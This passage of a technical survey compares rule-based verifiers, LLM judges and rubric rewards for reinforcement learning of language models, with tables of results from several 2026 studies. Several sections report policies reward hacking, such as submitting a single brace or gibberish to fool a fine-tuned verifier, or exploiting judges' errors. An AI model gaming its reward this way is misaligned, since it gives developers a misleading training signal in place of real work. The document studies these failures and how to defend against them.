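A second, more trustworthy score can supply that information during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure for rubric rewards in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family mark the same responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. The researchers track how far the two judges' scores differ and what share of criteria only the training judge credits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria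 that a weak judge had newly credited since the last check. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weak judge's scores were highest at or near the end, while the panel's peaked midway, so a developer watching only the training reward would have stopped too late.

Where an exact verifier exists, using it occasionally can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, the runs that had levelled off mostly recovered, but preventing the "python" collapse required an exact check every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. On open-ended tasks, the more trustworthy score usually has to come from another LLM judge, which the policy may also learn to fool, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

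## Where reference answers exist, which reward trains the better model?

Error rates and planted bugs give only indirect evidence about which reward to use. A more direct test is to train copies of the same model with different rewards and score them all with a grader that was not used in training. If the training data includes reference answers, the reward can come from a rule that compares each response with its reference, a language model that makes the same comparison, or a combination of the two.

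### Adding a judge to a rule in mathematics

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, a set of maths problems with short answers. In one run, Math-Verify alone computed the reward. In the others, a language model rechecked only the answers Math-Verify had rejected. The rechecking models included a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no training as a verifier, the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's, and General-Verifier, which another team had trained to compare answers. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on two other datasets.

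| Reward | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then untrained reasoning model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Rule, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then fine-tuned reasoning model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The first two columns average six maths benchmarks. The last gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

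On DeepscaleR, rechecking with the untrained model raised the average score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. The rule alone produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points gained. Most of the extra improvement came from harder tests. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.3 to 20.4, while the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rose by only half a point. The gap between training with and without rechecking did not close with more training.

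These scores come from the best checkpoints of single runs, so small differences mean little. The 3.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, for example, is only seven questions. But General-Verifier improved on the rule with all three datasets, which is better evidence than any single gap.

The gain on DeepscaleR is surprisingly large for such a small change in verifier accuracy. When Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on responses from a stronger model, the untrained recheck raised recall only from 93.5% to 96.8%. The rule's rejections of correct answers probably cluster on questions whose answers are hard to match, since correcting evenly spread rejections would hardly affect the updates. Without the recheck, the policy may never get a reward on some of these questions, however often it solves them.

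Rechecking the rule's rejections more accurately did not produce a better policy. On DeepscaleR, General-Verifier recovered 80% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. The untrained model recovered 50%, and 70% of the answers it accepted were right, but the policy trained with it scored 0.3 points higher. The fine-tuned model recovered 58%, with about the same precision as the untrained model, and produced a worse policy than either of the other two.

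### When the policy exploits the recheck

To see what went wrong with the fine-tuned model, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks until about iteration 450, then jumped while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply and the run collapsed. The two also diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. The score of 55.6 doesn't reflect the collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint.

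A direct test of the verifiers used 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the empty symbols. The untrained verifier accepted 23.6%, yet the policy never learned to exploit it during training. A stronger policy might have. This kind of test can find a weakness, but it can't show whether a particular policy will discover it.

xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, was much harder to fool. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in any of six representative categories. When it did the rechecking in a further run on DeepscaleR, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the untrained recheck. That test has only 30 problems, so xVerify's resistance to exploitation is clearer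 than any gain in the policy's ability.

Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that answer directly, because fake answers can mislead a verifier that writes out its reasoning. In the earlier experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies exploited the judges that did not reason, which seems to contradict this advice. However, those judges scored open-ended responses, while xVerify only had to compare a final answer with a reference. xVerify was also trained on different data from the other verifiers, so its resistance to fake answers may not come from the lack of written reasoning.

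### What a fallback can repair

The combination in these runs works as follows:

1. The rule compares the answer with the reference. If it accepts the answer, the reward is 1.
2. If the rule rejects the answer, the judge compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues' TinyV, named after the small model that does the rechecking, uses the same order. Because the judge sees only rejected answers, it can change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0. It can therefore repair the rule's false negatives but not its false positives, and it adds false positives of its own. If FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates, and the judge's rates apply to the answers that the rule rejected, the combined rates are

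$$\text{FNR} = \text{FNR}_{\text{rule}} \times \text{FNR}_{\text{judge}}$$

$$\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_{\text{rule}} + (1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{rule}}) \times \text{FPR}_{\text{judge}}$$

Suppose a rule rejects 12% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Adding a judge that recovers half of the rejected correct answers but accepts 5% of the wrong ones lowers the false-negative rate to 6% and raises the false-positive rate to 5%. Youden's J barely changes, rising from 0.88 to 0.89.

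Whether a fallback helps depends on how often the policy is right. By Rad and colleagues' formula, a fallback raises the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses from 1.93 to 2.09 when the policy is right 80% of the time. When the policy is right 10% of the time, the fallback lowers the gap from 3.11 to 2.57, and about a third of the rewards go to wrong answers. A fallback is therefore most useful on problems that the policy can often solve but whose answers are hard to match to the reference.

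Running the rule first also protects against a weak judge. On its own, the untrained reasoning model accepted only 77.4% of the correct DeepscaleR answers, fewer than the rule did, partly because it overcomplicated easy comparisons. Huang and colleagues used the rule first in every run with a model-based verifier, so their results don't show how well a judge would do alone.

HERO, another hybrid method, uses the rule to set the range of the reward and a model's score to place the reward within that range. In a simple version, a response that the rule rejects gets between 0 and 0.2, and one that it accepts gets between 0.8 and 1. The table applies both combinations to the earlier angle question, whose reference answer is $\pi/4$. It assumes that the judge gives full marks to every answer except $\pi/3$, which gets zero.

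| Answer | Rule alone | Judge as fallback | Judge within the rule's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi/4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $\pi/3$ (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A single brace | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The fallback rewards 45°, which the rule wrongly rejects, but it also rewards the brace. With bounded scores, neither can earn as much as an answer the rule accepts.

The bounds offer less protection when the rule rejects every response in a group. If the judge gives full marks to one of eight rejected responses and zero to the others, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that response the same advantage it would get as the group's only correct answer. A developer could avoid this by skipping the division or reducing the weight of such groups.

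### Reference answers that run to a paragraph

Rules work less well when the reference answer is a passage of text. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese school maths problems whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with 1.3 words in the MATH dataset. They also used college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, with the multiple-choice options removed.

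The rule accepted a response if it contained the reference answer. The alternatives were two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts. Each row below is a training algorithm related to GRPO, and each pair of numbers gives the percentage of correct answers in maths and then in the exam subjects.

| Algorithm | Rule | 72B judge | Trained 7B judge |
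|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2 / 24.2 | 62.7 / 26.6 | 62.5 / 27.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5 / 25.0 | 61.6 / 30.3 | 62.0 / 29.1 |
| RLOO | 58.5 / 26.3 | 61.6 / 28.4 | 63.0 / 28.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 43.4 and 15.0. Both judges beat the rule in every row, by 1.8 to 5.5 points. The trained 7B judge did about as well as the one ten times its size, so a similar gain takes much less compute. A 7B judge without that training reached only 58.8% in maths, little better than the rule.

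But Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its grading errors would have scored well in the test too. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.86), which makes a large bias less likely.

The gap also depended on how long training continued. With 60,000 maths problems, the policy rewarded by the rule scored 63.1 and the one rewarded by the trained judge scored 63.6. With 100,000, the rule's policy fell to 51.7 while the judge's rose to 65.0. On the exam questions, the rule's policy fell steadily from 26.2 with 20,000 questions to 16.9 with 100,000.

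Su and colleagues see this as evidence that model-based rewards scale better, but it may instead reflect a weakness in this particular rule. The rule passes a response that lists several possible answers if one of them matches the reference, so the policy could have learned to write such lists. An exact-match rule that checked a single final answer would not reward such lists, but it would reject even more correct responses to these questions.

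On WebInstruct, a collection of questions from the web, the policy rewarded by the trained judge scored 44.0 and the policy rewarded by the rule scored 33.9. That 10.1-point gap is nearly three times the one Huang and colleagues found with WebInstruct-Verified. They used a more sophisticated rule and a multiple-choice test, and both probably narrowed their gap. Judges seem to help on free-form answers in both studies, but their advantage over a well-built rule is probably closer to the gap Huang and colleagues found.

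### A penalty that makes rejections worse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between rule-based and judge-based rewards in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions using retrieved web pages, or to say it didn't know. A correct answer earned +1, saying it didn't know earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −1. They measured truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

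| Verifier used in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Simple rule | 0% | 3.6% | 96.4% | −3.6 |
| LLM judge | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

With the rule, the policy stopped answering almost entirely. The reward explains why. If the verifier accepts an answer with probability *a*, answering earns an average of

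$$a \times 1 + (1-a) \times (-1) = 2a - 1$$

Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only if *a*, the probability that the answer is marked correct, is above one half. Suppose a rule recognises 40% of correct answers. Even on a question the policy always gets right, answering then earns −0.2 on average, so the policy gets more reward by saying "I don't know".

Factual questions often have reference answers that are hard to match with a rule. For a question about how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the reference is a sentence explaining that she has never won it but has been nominated twice. The judge accepted the policy's answer of "0".

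If rewards were only 1 and 0, a rejected answer would earn the same as an admission of ignorance, so false negatives would slow learning without making abstention score higher than answering. A developer who penalises wrong answers therefore needs a verifier with higher recall. Wei and colleagues compared the two verifiers on only one model, but the collapse is too large to attribute to the grader. Two other LLM judges also gave similar scores, 35.6 and 39.7, to the policy trained with a judge.

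### Partial credit from a deterministic rule

A deterministic rule can also give partial credit. Token F1 compares the words in the answer with those in the reference. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference is "New York City" and the answer is "New York", *P* is 1, *R* is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. An exact-match rule would give 0.

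Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared the two rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that learned to search Wikipedia before answering. They also tested a third reward, which used F1 but gave at least 0.1 to any answer in the right format. They trained with three random seeds per reward and tested on more than 51,000 questions from seven benchmarks. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference at the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. Before training, that share was 9.2%.

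| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Token F1 with a minimum for format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

Training on exact match gave the lowest score with all three seeds, even though the test measured exact matches. If the rewards made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times with a probability of 1/27, or about 4%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers chose the best checkpoints using the test questions. Longer training also helped exact match catch up. With seed 44, its policy reached 31.8% after 310 steps, slightly ahead of the policy trained on F1 with the format minimum.

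Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gave too many groups identical rewards. Early in training, about 4.5% of answers were exact matches. If every answer had that chance of matching, 79% of the groups of five would contain no match and cause no update. F1 can still rank the answers in such a group. The researchers didn't record how often groups had identical rewards, but gradients were smallest with exact match for every seed, which fits the explanation.

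The policy trained on exact match was worse mainly at finishing, rather than at choosing answers. On questions that required several steps, it failed to complete 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the format minimum. Among attempts that finished after two searches, it was right slightly more often than the other policies.

Partial credit doesn't always help. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. Su and colleagues also tried Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. It did worse than their yes-or-no rule with all three algorithms, and in one case the policy's maths score ended lower than it started. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in correct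 responses lowered the reward. F1 on a short extracted answer largely avoids that problem.

Variation between seeds makes the other comparisons less certain too. With exact match, the score varied by 5.2 points across seeds, more than twice the gain Huang and colleagues got from adding a judge on DeepscaleR. Larger models may vary less, but a gap of two or three points between single runs could easily be chance.

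### A proof checker against a judge

The judges in the previous comparisons could see the reference answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, tested rewards that could not, on a dataset where references existed for comparison. They trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. One reward came from Qwen2.5-72B, which judged each response without a reference. Another came from Lean, the proof checker, in four steps:

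1. The policy answers the problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A language model translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement, and another checks the translation.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement in Lean.
4. If a proof succeeds, every response with the candidate answer gets 1 and the others get 0.

If no proof succeeds, the candidate answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. The simplest option is to give every response in the group a reward of 0, which causes no update. *JURY-RL* instead uses a fallback called ResZero, which gives the candidate a small penalty and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose four responses give the candidate answer, three agree on a second answer and one gives a third. With the paper's settings, the advantages are about −0.02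 for the candidate, +0.84 for the second answer, which has no proof either, and −2.42 for the third.

The table gives the average score on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference answer | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| LLM judge without a reference | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Proof, otherwise 0 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 45.7 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 39.1 | 32.8 | 46.9 |

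Simple matching with the reference beat the judge on all three models, from two families. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the judges that beat the rule-based reward could see the reference. Judges therefore seem much more useful for comparing an answer with its reference than for deciding without one whether a short maths answer is right.

Proof checking with ResZero also beat the judge on every model, but it did so only on Qwen2.5-7B when the fallback was zeros. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the fallback. The proof check was still more precise than the judge. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge. However, it accepted only 88.0% of correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%.

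The proof check is also slower. For Qwen2.5-7B, a training step without external verification took about 100 seconds. Checking one answer to each of 128 problems added about 80 seconds with the judge and 200 with Lean, although stored verdicts made later steps faster. Matching answers with references avoids this delay, and it trained the best version of Qwen2.5-7B. On the two smaller models, the proof check with ResZero scored less than a point higher than reference matching.

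## On open-ended tasks, does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A request for medical or legal advice has no reference answer to match, so developers often write a rubric and have an LLM judge mark each criterion. In the experiments so far, measuring how well judges agree with trusted labels helps to identify very weak ones, but it often fails to identify the judge that trains the best model.

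### From criteria to a reward

The judge gives criterion *j* a verdict $v_j$, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight $w_j$, which is negative if the criterion describes bad behaviour. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose a user writes that their father fainted at dinner and came round after a minute. A rubric with four criteria might look like this:

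| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | +10 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +6 | not met | met |
| Says to keep him lying down until he feels better | +4 | met | met |
| Makes a false medical claim | −5 | met | not met |

Response A earns (10 + 4 − 5)/20 = 0.45, and response B earns 20/20 = 1. A response that made a false claim and met no other criterion would earn −0.25. The judge has to report whether the bad behaviour occurred, not whether the response is good. If it marked the last criterion "met" for response B because the medical facts were right, B's reward would fall to 0.75.

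Some projects rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, here by adding 5 to the points and dividing by 25. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the original and rescaled rewards produce the same advantages.

These four verdicts can produce 14 different rewards, whereas a single right-or-wrong verdict can produce only two. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives partly correct responses some credit, and shows that independent errors partly cancel. If every verdict has the same noise variance and all weights are positive, the reward's noise variance is smaller than a single verdict's by a factor of $(\sum w_j)^2 / \sum w_j^2$. That factor is 12 for twelve equally weighted criteria, but only 2.6 for the three positive criteria above because one weight is so large. Errors that the judge makes on many criteria at once don't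 cancel.

### Twelve judges compared

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how well a judge's agreement with stronger models predicts the quality of the policy it trains. Three of the four authors had also run the earlier experiments with flipped rewards, but here the errors came from real judges. The tasks came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and from the legal and finance parts of PRBench, a similar benchmark for professional work.

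They screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided reference verdicts and later scored the trained policies. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the training settings were the same for every judge. The table shows HealthBench scores out of 100. The mixed set combines hard and easier tasks.

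| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | 8B policy, mixed set | 8B policy, hard tasks | 1.7B policy, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 42 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 37 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 44 | 32 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 46 | 32 | not completed |
| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 42 | 29 | 29 |
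| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 73% | 41 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 67% | 39 | 29 | 25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 66% | 38 | 27 | 28 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 34 | 21 | 3 |
| None (before training) | | 33 | 16 | 29 |

Grok 4.20 agreed with the reference judges less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but the 8B policy trained with Grok 4.20 scored nine points higher on the mixed set. In finance, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest agreement of eight judges, at 90%, but the policy trained with it scored only 38. The policies trained with five other judges, whose agreement was between 81% and 89%, all scored 45.

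Response length may explain part of that result. The share of responses that hit the 5,000-token limit rose from 9% to 96% over the training of the finance policy with GPT-OSS-120B, and a response cut off at the limit can miss criteria it would have met later. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with five judges and identical rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B, 97% of the policy's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A judge's agreement rate on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how long the policy's responses will become.

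Two judges seriously damaged the policies they trained. LFM2 24B was right about half the time, and its precision and recall imply a Youden's J below 0.1, so its verdicts were nearly random. The 1.7B policy it trained went from writing about 800 tokens per response to about one. The damage from Qwen3 8B is harder to explain, because it agreed with the reference judges almost as often as Qwen3 235B did, but every policy it trained collapsed. In the screening test, it had failed to return a verdict on 8% of the criteria, more than any other chosen judge, but Plesner and colleagues don't know whether that caused the collapse.

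Milder losses were common in the smallest policy. Training with seven of the eleven judges left the 1.7B policy below its starting score on the mixed set, and one of those judges, GPT-OSS-20B, had 84% agreement. Nine of the eleven raised the policy's score on hard tasks, so the losses must have come from the easier ones.

Overall, a judge's accuracy had some predictive value. With the Qwen3 8B judge left out, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge, while how often a judge repeated its own verdicts accounted for less than 1%. For the 8B policy alone, with the Qwen3 8B judge included, no single measure accounted for more than about 10%. These figures only describe the runs they were calculated from, so they may not hold for new judges.

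### What a cheaper judge costs the policy

Grading 1,000 responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B. A 100-step run needs about 96,000 grades, which would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Opus marked one criterion per call while the training judges marked up to three, but most of the gap comes from the price per token, because Opus used only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma with the same settings.

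Across all the 8B comparisons, the policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point below the best policy. Plesner and colleagues singled out Gemma after seeing these results, so a developer who has to choose in advance may do worse. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, which requires no training runs, led to policies that scored 2.7 points below the best on average and 6.2 points below on HealthBench's mixed set.

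*QUBRIC* (2026) also reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge trained a policy competitive with those trained by a 235-billion-parameter judge and a frontier model. Developers can save money by using a strong model once, to write the rubrics, and a cheaper model to apply them. Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to write the rubrics and GPT-OSS-20B to apply them.

However, the twelve-judge study didn't include a policy trained with any of the three reference judges, so it can't show whether they would do better than Gemma. The reference verdicts also came from models, not people, and the three models all agreed on only 81.5% of 454 criteria. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be about 6%. If a policy learned to write responses that mislead LLM judges in general, as happened in the earlier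 experiment with reasoning judges, the reference models might reward those responses too.

The policies all came from the Qwen3 family and had at most 8 billion parameters. There were no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so gaps of two or three points between judges could be chance. The collapses and the nine-point gap between Grok and GPT-OSS-20B are harder to explain by chance.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

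The same model can be a better or worse judge depending on how it gives its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* started from a common set-up, in which the judge marks one criterion at a time, writing a critique and then answering true or false. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, having the judge give a rating from 0 to 10, write its critique after the verdict or not at all, or mark every criterion in a single call.

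They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. Either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B served as the judge, giving eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They tested each trained policy on two sets of questions, which gave 16 comparisons for every change, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers. To measure accuracy, they compared the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. They measured repeated-call agreement by having the judge mark the same response five times. Reward ties are pairs of responses in a group with identical rewards.

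| Change to the judge | Accuracy | Repeated-call agreement | Reward ties | Average change in policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instead of true/false | Higher in 3 of 4 cases with the 3B judge, lower in all 4 with the 20B judge | Higher in 7 of 8 | Fewer in 8 of 8 | +0.4 points (3B), +1.1 (20B) |
| Critique after the verdict instead of before | Highest of the three critique formats in 5 of 8 | Highest with no critique at all | More in 6 of 8 | +1.8 (3B), +0.1 (20B) |
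| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Lower in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 | −1.2 (3B), −0.4 (20B) |

Ratings trained the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence because chance alone would produce 10 or more about 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, however, ratings trained the better policy in 7 of 8 comparisons, despite being less accurate in all 8.

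Putting the critique after the verdict helped only with the 3B judge, where it raised the score on all eight tests. A likely reason is that when a weak judge writes the critique first, it can make a mistake there and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

Marking all the criteria together takes fewer calls but made the 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria in roughly the first half of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B's marking changed much less. In a small follow-up, a 7-billion-parameter policy also served as its own judge. Ratings and late critiques each did better on three of four tests, and marking criteria together had no consistent effect.

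### How a less accurate rating can be more useful

Suppose the criterion about warning signs requires three signs, and one response lists two while another lists none. A true/false judge correctly rejects both, so it is 100% accurate on this criterion, but its equal scores don't train the policy to favor the first response. Suppose another judge rates them 5 and 1 out of 10, while the reference ratings are 7 and 0. Its errors of two points and one point count as 85% accuracy in this study, but it ranks the responses correctly.

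When a judge makes the same error on every response in a group, the error lowers its accuracy but cancels out in GRPO. A judge that rated every response two points too low would be only 80% accurate but would produce the same advantages as perfect ratings.

Ratings also make the reward for a borderline response less noisy. A true/false judge may give the response full credit on one call and none on the next, while a rating might move only from 5 to 6. The researchers' measure of repeated-call agreement counts a one-point difference as 90% agreement, so part of the apparent gain in consistency comes from the finer scale, although the reward does change by less. The accuracy figures for the two formats are harder to compare, because the reference was a majority vote for true/false verdicts and an average for ratings.

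Fewer ties don't always mean a better policy. The 3B judge produced fewer ties in all four cases when it wrote its critique before the verdict rather than after, yet the policies were worse on every test. With GPT-OSS-20B and the 1.7B policy, dropping the critique raised the share of tied pairs on medical questions from 35% to 69% but barely changed the policy's scores. This is possibly because random differences between verdicts also break ties, so a low tie rate may only mean that the judge is inconsistent.

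Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained graded verdicts without asking the judge for a rating. They fed each criterion and response to a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained a linear classifier to turn the model's internal state into a probability that the response met the criterion. Used as the reward, these probabilities raised a policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote yes-or-no verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to grade. But the small judge was also much more accurate on such questions, with an F1 score (averaged over met and unmet criteria) of 0.84 against 0.61, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from graded rewards.

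### Why some judges push a policy backwards

Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less on VerifyBench's ordinary test made the policy worse, while judges at 92% or more improved it. In the twelve-judge study, however, six of the seven judges with agreement between 66% and 78% clearly improved the 8B policy on hard medical tasks.

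Those percentages measure different things. In the maths experiment, one verdict decides the whole reward. A rubric reward combines many verdicts, 11 to 18 per task on average in the twelve-judge study. Suppose a judge gets each verdict right 75% of the time, with independent errors. With one verdict per answer, it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 56% of the time, ties them 38% of the time and reverses them 6% of the time. If one response meets nine of twelve equally weighted criteria and another meets three, the same judge ranks them correctly about 88% of the time. Extra criteria can't make up for the errors of a judge like LFM2 24B, because adding up nearly random verdicts gives a nearly random reward.

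Random errors alone don't explain the harm in mathematics, because an accuracy of 81% on VerifyBench's ordinary test means a J of 0.62, which should only slow learning. Either the judges did worse on the policy's own responses, or their errors favoured some kinds of wrong answer. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to biased rewards. They tested no judges between 81% and 92% accuracy, so neither figure is a reliable threshold, even for maths.

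Judge accuracy also seems to matter more in longer training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of frontier models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. With GPT-4o-mini, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with GPT-OSS-120B it was still rising at the end of training. The medical runs in the twelve-judge study lasted only about 100 steps, which may be too few for a similar decline to appear.

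### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

A judge can apply a rubric incorrectly, or apply it correctly when the rubric rewards a bad response. A more accurate judge can fix only the first problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that all three frontier models rejected. In 36%, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in the other 29% it accepted a related statement that was too vague or meant something different. For the fainting question, a judge would make this last mistake if it accepted "watch for anything unusual" as a list of warning signs. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

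In a test for faults in the rubrics, the frontier models compared responses from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

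The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The fainting rubric has a similar gap. A response that met all three positive criteria and avoided false claims could add ten paragraphs on unrelated heart conditions and still get full marks from a perfect judge.

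Judge errors and rubric faults can combine to lower a model's quality. Training with the stronger judge reduced the decline in overall medical quality from 2.3 points to 1.0. The evidence that the rubrics caused the remaining decline is correlational. Frontier models, rather than people, compared the responses, and they might penalise long answers more than patients or doctors would.

Changing the reward can help more directly than changing the judge. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average response shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the score on a HealthBench sample rose from 29.6 to 31.4. The rubric matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written with access to reference answers, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. In another study they cite,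 incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, but negating the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. With a negated rubric, a more accurate judge would reward the wrong behaviour more reliably.

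## What makes a judge's reward steadier, and at what cost?

A developer who has chosen a judge and a rubric can still change how the judge's output becomes a reward. Most such changes reduce re-scoring variance, which is how much the score varies when the judge scores the same response again, but few affect errors that the judge repeats.

| Remedy | Re-run noise | Systematic error | Price | Evidence |
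|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Lower | Can make it permanent | None | Fixed responses |
| Caching | Gone, but only for repeated text | Unchanged | Saves calls | A training run, without a comparison |
| Averaging or voting | Falls with the number of calls | Unchanged | More calls | Fixed responses |
| Expected score from token probabilities | Lower | Mostly unchanged | Access to the probabilities | Fixed responses and training |
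| Panel of judges | Lower | Lower if the judges err differently | A call per judge | Training |
| Calibration | Unchanged | Corrects over- and underconfidence | Labelled responses | Training |
| Correction for error rates | Unchanged or higher | Corrects average rates only | Labelled responses | Training |

### Measuring the noise first

In the *Thomson* project, Chen and colleagues check how noisy a judge is before they train with it. The judge scores a fixed set of responses several times with identical settings. The calculation then has three steps:

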